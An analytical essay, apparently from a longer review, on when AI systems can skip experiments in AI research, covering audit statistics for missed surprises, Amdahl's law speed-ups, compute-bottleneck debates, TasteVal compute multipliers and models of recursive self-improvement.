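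Oliver Sourbut's *You can't skip exploration* is closer to the proposal than its title suggests. Sourbut describes research taste as a learned feel for the value of information, which is what Greenblatt wants AI systems to estimate. He also accepts that an imperfect model of the world can help researchers reason about likely outcomes, and he counts this reasoning as part of exploration. His main disagreement is with the first commenter, over whether a good enough reasoner could infer an unknown detail from existing results. That probably depends on the detail. A forecaster with a thousand records of learning rates may not need another, but those records might contain nothing about how a new type of network behaves.

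Sourbut also distinguishes the quality of today's experiments from how much taste researchers will gain for choosing later ones. The skipping rule leaves out this second benefit unless the team adds it. For example, if a run takes 100 GPU-hours and skipping it has an expected loss of 30, the run becomes worth doing when it would also save 80 by improving later forecasts. This benefit should be largest when a team starts a new kind of work, and shrink as its records grow.

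### Random audits

A laboratory can estimate the rate of missed surprises by running a random sample of the experiments it has marked for skipping. To avoid hindsight bias, it should write down each forecast and the decision based on it before drawing the sample. It should also run the sampled experiments at full length, since a shortened run would miss a surprise like grokking.

If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no surprises in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

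p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 runs produce no surprises, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Just 89 runs without a surprise are enough to show that it is below the 3.3% threshold. The policy can still be justified after a few surprises. If four of the 300 runs produced a decision-changing surprise, the upper limit on the rate would be about 3%, which is still below the threshold.

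Auditing 300 experiments at 100 GPU-hours each takes 30,000 GPU-hours. This would be wasteful for a laboratory that planned to skip only 400 experiments, but reasonable for one that planned to skip 10,000 and save a million GPU-hours. The audit also gives the forecaster feedback on its most confident predictions.

These limits hold only if the sample is random. Su and colleagues found that their model learned more from a limited number of tests when they chose cases where, among other things, earlier predictions had been wrong. A laboratory could train its forecaster the same way, but it would then find more surprises than in a typical sample, so it needs a separate random sample to measure the rate. It can audit high-stakes experiments more often if it corrects for this afterwards. For instance, if it audits 5% of low-stakes experiments and 50% of high-stakes ones, it should count each low-stakes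 surprise as 20 and each high-stakes surprise as two.

The result also applies only to the forecaster and the kinds of work in the sample. If all 300 experiments relied on the same assumption, finding no surprises might show only that the assumption held during the audit.

Even if an audit of 300 runs finds no surprises, it provides little evidence about rarer surprises with larger consequences. If each skipped experiment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing a result worth 200,000 GPU-hours, the audit will find no such result 74% of the time. The laboratory would need about 8,600 runs without such a surprise, using 860,000 GPU-hours, to show that the chance was below the break-even point of about 1 in 2,900.

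A team can still reduce some of the losses from skipping experiments by testing the combined result before making a large commitment. Suppose that 500 skipped experiments all influence the design of one very large training run, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hiding a flaw that would waste 200,000 GPU-hours. The expected loss is 100,000 GPU-hours. A test that used 5,000 GPU-hours and revealed half of the flaws in time would save about 50,000. But the test can only find problems in the chosen design, so it won't reveal a better method that the team would have found in a skipped experiment.

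## How much skipping experiments could speed up AI research

A laboratory that skips experiments saves time and computing power. How much time it can save depends on how much of its work is spent waiting for results. The value of the saved computing power depends on whether a shortage of it would hold back AI systems doing research, which is disputed.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as that part's share of the total time. He was writing about computers with many processors, but the rule applies to any series of steps. If one part takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

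1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Suppose waiting for experiments takes 80% of a project's time, and thinking, coding and everything else take 20%. If AI systems did everything else instantly but still waited for every result, the project would go only 1.25 times as fast. If the other work took as long as before, skipping half of the waiting would leave 60% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.67. Skipping 90% would leave 28%, a speed-up of 3.6, and skipping every experiment would leave 20%, a speed-up of five.

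These figures assume that every forecast was good enough to act on. If wrongly skipped experiments cause rework equal to 10% of the original time, skipping 90% of the waiting leaves 38% of the original time, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6. Rework reduces the speed-up more when the other work is fast, because it then makes up a larger share of the remaining time.

| Waiting skipped | Speed-up with other work at today's speed | Speed-up with other work ten times as fast |
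|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Half | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 90%, with 10% rework | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The 80% figure is only an example. Laboratories run many experiments at once, and researchers often work on something else while they wait. Only waits in the longest chain of dependent steps delay the project, so a laboratory could skip hundreds of experiments outside that chain without finishing any sooner.

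Some runs can't be skipped, because the trained model is the product. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that large training runs can take three months or more. If a company spent six months on research and then three months on training for each new model, eliminating the research time would let it produce models only three times as fast. The company might shorten training by making it more efficient, or keep improving an existing model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

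### Whether compute would hold back automated researchers

According to Chan and colleagues, once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The company would then have far more ideas than it could test. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out the sceptics' case before arguing against it. Sceptics say that machine learning is empirical, experiments take compute, and better planning can stretch that compute only so far. After that, they argue, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and each advance needs more experiments.

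Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula that combines two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking that AI systems do, and α sets the relative weight of the two inputs. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can raise the pace. With compute fixed at K = 1, even unlimited thinking then can't raise the pace above α^(1/ρ).

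Davidson sets α at one half. The maximum is then 32 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2, but only about six times if ρ is −0.4. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had pointed to an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to roughly −0.4. Other estimates, from across the economy, imply maximums between two and 100 times today's pace.

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these estimates for AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

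When he considers the maximum speed directly, he argues that with abundant thinking, AI systems could run smaller experiments, design them much better and stop them early wherever possible. He therefore finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which suggests a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements. Sceptics can accept every item on his list and still argue that the gains run out sooner than he expects.

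Davidson also argues that experiments, not compute, are the scarce input. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic would say that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that their number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow. This is a good reply but not a decisive one, because companies also hired many more researchers over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

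In this formula, the effect of research taste depends on how we classify it. If taste is a kind of thinking, it belongs in L, and even unlimited taste would leave the pace below the maximum. If it makes each unit of compute yield more progress, it multiplies K and raises the maximum in proportion. With a ρ of −0.4, doubling the progress from each experiment would raise the maximum from about six to about 11. Skipping predictable experiments has this second effect because it frees compute for more informative ones.

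The available data don't settle the dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) collects figures on compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the paper's basic model, compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily. After accounting for the growing size of the leading AI models, the same data suggest that each input limits the other. The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

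Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed for the same reason. They add that more research might improve the methods for extrapolating from small models. In 2025 Davidson put the chance of a software-driven explosion despite compute limits at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as a gain within a year worth at least 100,000 times as much training compute, without more hardware. The wide range is reasonable because the estimate depends so much on one unmeasured fact.

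### What TasteVal's compute multiplier measures

TasteVal expresses research taste as a compute multiplier, the efficiency measure mentioned earlier. It is the compute the best expert uses to reach a given score, divided by the compute the AI model uses to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn compare two runs at the weaker run's final score, then average over repeated runs and tasks. Weak models may never reach a score useful for comparison with an expert, so the researchers compare them with another AI model and convert the result.

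The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, a difference due mostly to the experts' pay.

Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the same score in less than half the experimental time. By Amdahl's law, if experiments take 80% of a project's time and everything else stays the same, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/2.3) = 1.8. The ends of the multiplier's interval give factors of 1.1 and 2.6. These estimates assume that the advantage carries over from TasteVal's tasks, which have quick and reliable scores, to ordinary research.

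GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a multiplier of 0.28, about an eighth of Opus 5.5's. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. If this rate continued for another year, the multiplier would reach about 37, and a model would match the experts' 40 hours of experiments in just over one hour.

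The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared how much each model and the best expert improved on the score of a deliberately weak solution. Opus 5.5's improvement was only 14% larger than the expert's, and the ratio of model to expert improvement has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. So recent models reach an expert's result much faster than earlier ones did, but don't go much beyond it. A laboratory that wants better results than its experts can achieve may gain less than the compute multiplier suggests.

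The multiplier covers all skill in designing experiments and learning from them. A model could get a high multiplier without skipping any experiments, by starting with a better idea, combining several questions in one run or interpreting a result correctly. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, while the best experts proposed about 49, but this doesn't show that Opus 5.5 skipped half of them, because a single experiment can include several training runs. Those proposed by Fable 5.1, another leading model, often did.

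Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This saves compute, but Jaffe and Sherburn consider it a weakness. A count of skipped experiments would include these omissions along with the justified ones.

### Longer thinking between runs

One of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests comes closer to measuring the value of forecasts. A model normally waits idly while an experiment runs, but they made Opus 5.0 keep working until it had produced 200,000 tokens of thinking and other output or the experiment had finished. The model wrote down the numeric predictions mentioned earlier, set conditions for stopping a run early, and searched the literature much more widely.

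Opus 5.0 became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, and its total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be a large gain, no gain or a small loss. The test also covered only six of the eight tasks.

Even if the gain is real, the predictions may not have caused it. The better literature search could have improved the model's ideas, and stopping poor runs early saves compute even if the model skips no experiments. The model cancelled an average of 3.4 experiments per attempt with the extra thinking and 1.25 without it, although the second figure comes from all eight tasks. It proposed about 23 experiments per attempt in each case, but this doesn't show how many it skipped, because the rules required it to use its whole compute budget. To isolate the value of skipping, a test would have to vary only the model's access to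 forecasts, with the same thinking time and reading.

### The AI Futures Model

Forecasters need to estimate how quickly research taste will improve, and so far they have mostly relied on expert judgement. The AI Futures Model, a simulation by the AI Futures Project, predicts when AI systems will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Some runs produce a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last through better taste alone.

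A simplified version shows when this happens. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Let β be the number of times research effort must double, over the same stretch, to keep progress at a constant rate as ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(β − m)

times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and m is 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If m is only 0.8, each takes 15% longer, and progress slows down. A modest change in how fast taste improves can therefore switch the outcome from slowing to speeding up.

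To compare TasteVal with the simulation, Jaffe and Sherburn related their results to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points on the index. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed about eight points per doubling in his settings for the AI Futures Model. When Jaffe and Sherburn used 4.6 instead, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

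They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", for good reason. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on one chip. It also assumes equal progress in the parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing worthwhile problems. The 95% interval for the estimate of 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original value. The jump from 51% to 88% is therefore better evidence that the simulation is sensitive to this number than that the original value was wrong.

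### Cunningham's threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, and that this adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. The loop sustains itself if the extra points then add more than 1% to research effort. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by more than

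1%/0.065 ≈ 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. The company's models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave little clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

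But the threshold is uncertain. The 1% return is based on the assumption that algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency grew tenfold each year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall by roughly half, to about 7%, below the 9%. Two members of the team call their estimates "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

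Cunningham's team left research taste for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn added it. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experimental compute about 15% more productive. Let E be the share of research spending that goes to experiments and A the share spent on running AI researchers. Let γ be the proportional gain in an AI researcher's output per ECI point, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. Jaffe and Sherburn's condition for a self-sustaining loop then amounts to

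0.151E + γA > 0.154.

Suppose a fully automated laboratory spends half its budget on experiments and half on AI researchers, and γ is 0.2. The left side is 0.176, so progress sustains itself. If a laboratory instead splits its budget equally among experiments, AI researchers and people, the left side is only 0.117. Even with γ at 0.3, it would be 0.150, just short of the threshold.

The result therefore depends heavily on full automation, which hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. The calculation also assumes that γ doesn't already include better experimental taste. If it does, the calculation counts that skill twice and overstates the strength of the loop.

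### Where the surprise rate matters

The forecast substitutions don't use a surprise rate directly. TasteVal's 2.3 doesn't need one either, because the measured compute already includes what the model wasted on wrong predictions. But applying that number to frontier research assumes that wrong predictions are no more common there and waste no more compute. That assumption is doubtful for very large runs and untried ideas.

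The dispute over compute depends on how often results from small experiments fail to hold for large models. If they rarely fail, AI systems can replace many large experiments with small ones, and Davidson's higher maximum speeds become more plausible. A low surprise rate in small experiments wouldn't by itself show that their results hold for large models.

In the original example, Amdahl's limits of 1.25 and five follow from the 80% share of waiting and don't depend on the surprise rate. How close a laboratory gets to the upper limit does depend on that rate, because missed surprises cause rework. Suppose the waiting consists of 100 equally long experiments, run one after another, and the laboratory skips 90 of them. The table gives the original time divided by the average new time, for two sizes of loss.

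| Chance of a decision-changing surprise in each skipped experiment | Speed-up if each missed one costs 5% of the original time | Speed-up if each costs 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

At a 5% surprise rate, skipping experiments doubles the laboratory's speed if each mistake adds 5% of the original time, but slows it down if each adds 20%. Each experiment takes 0.8% of the original time, so skipping saves time on average if the surprise rate is below 0.8/5 = 16% in the first case and 0.8/20 = 4% in the second.

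The rate matters even more if AI systems speed up the other work tenfold but each missed surprise still adds 5% of the original time. A laboratory with a 1% rate would then work 6.9 times as fast as before, and one with a 5% rate only 3.1 times as fast.
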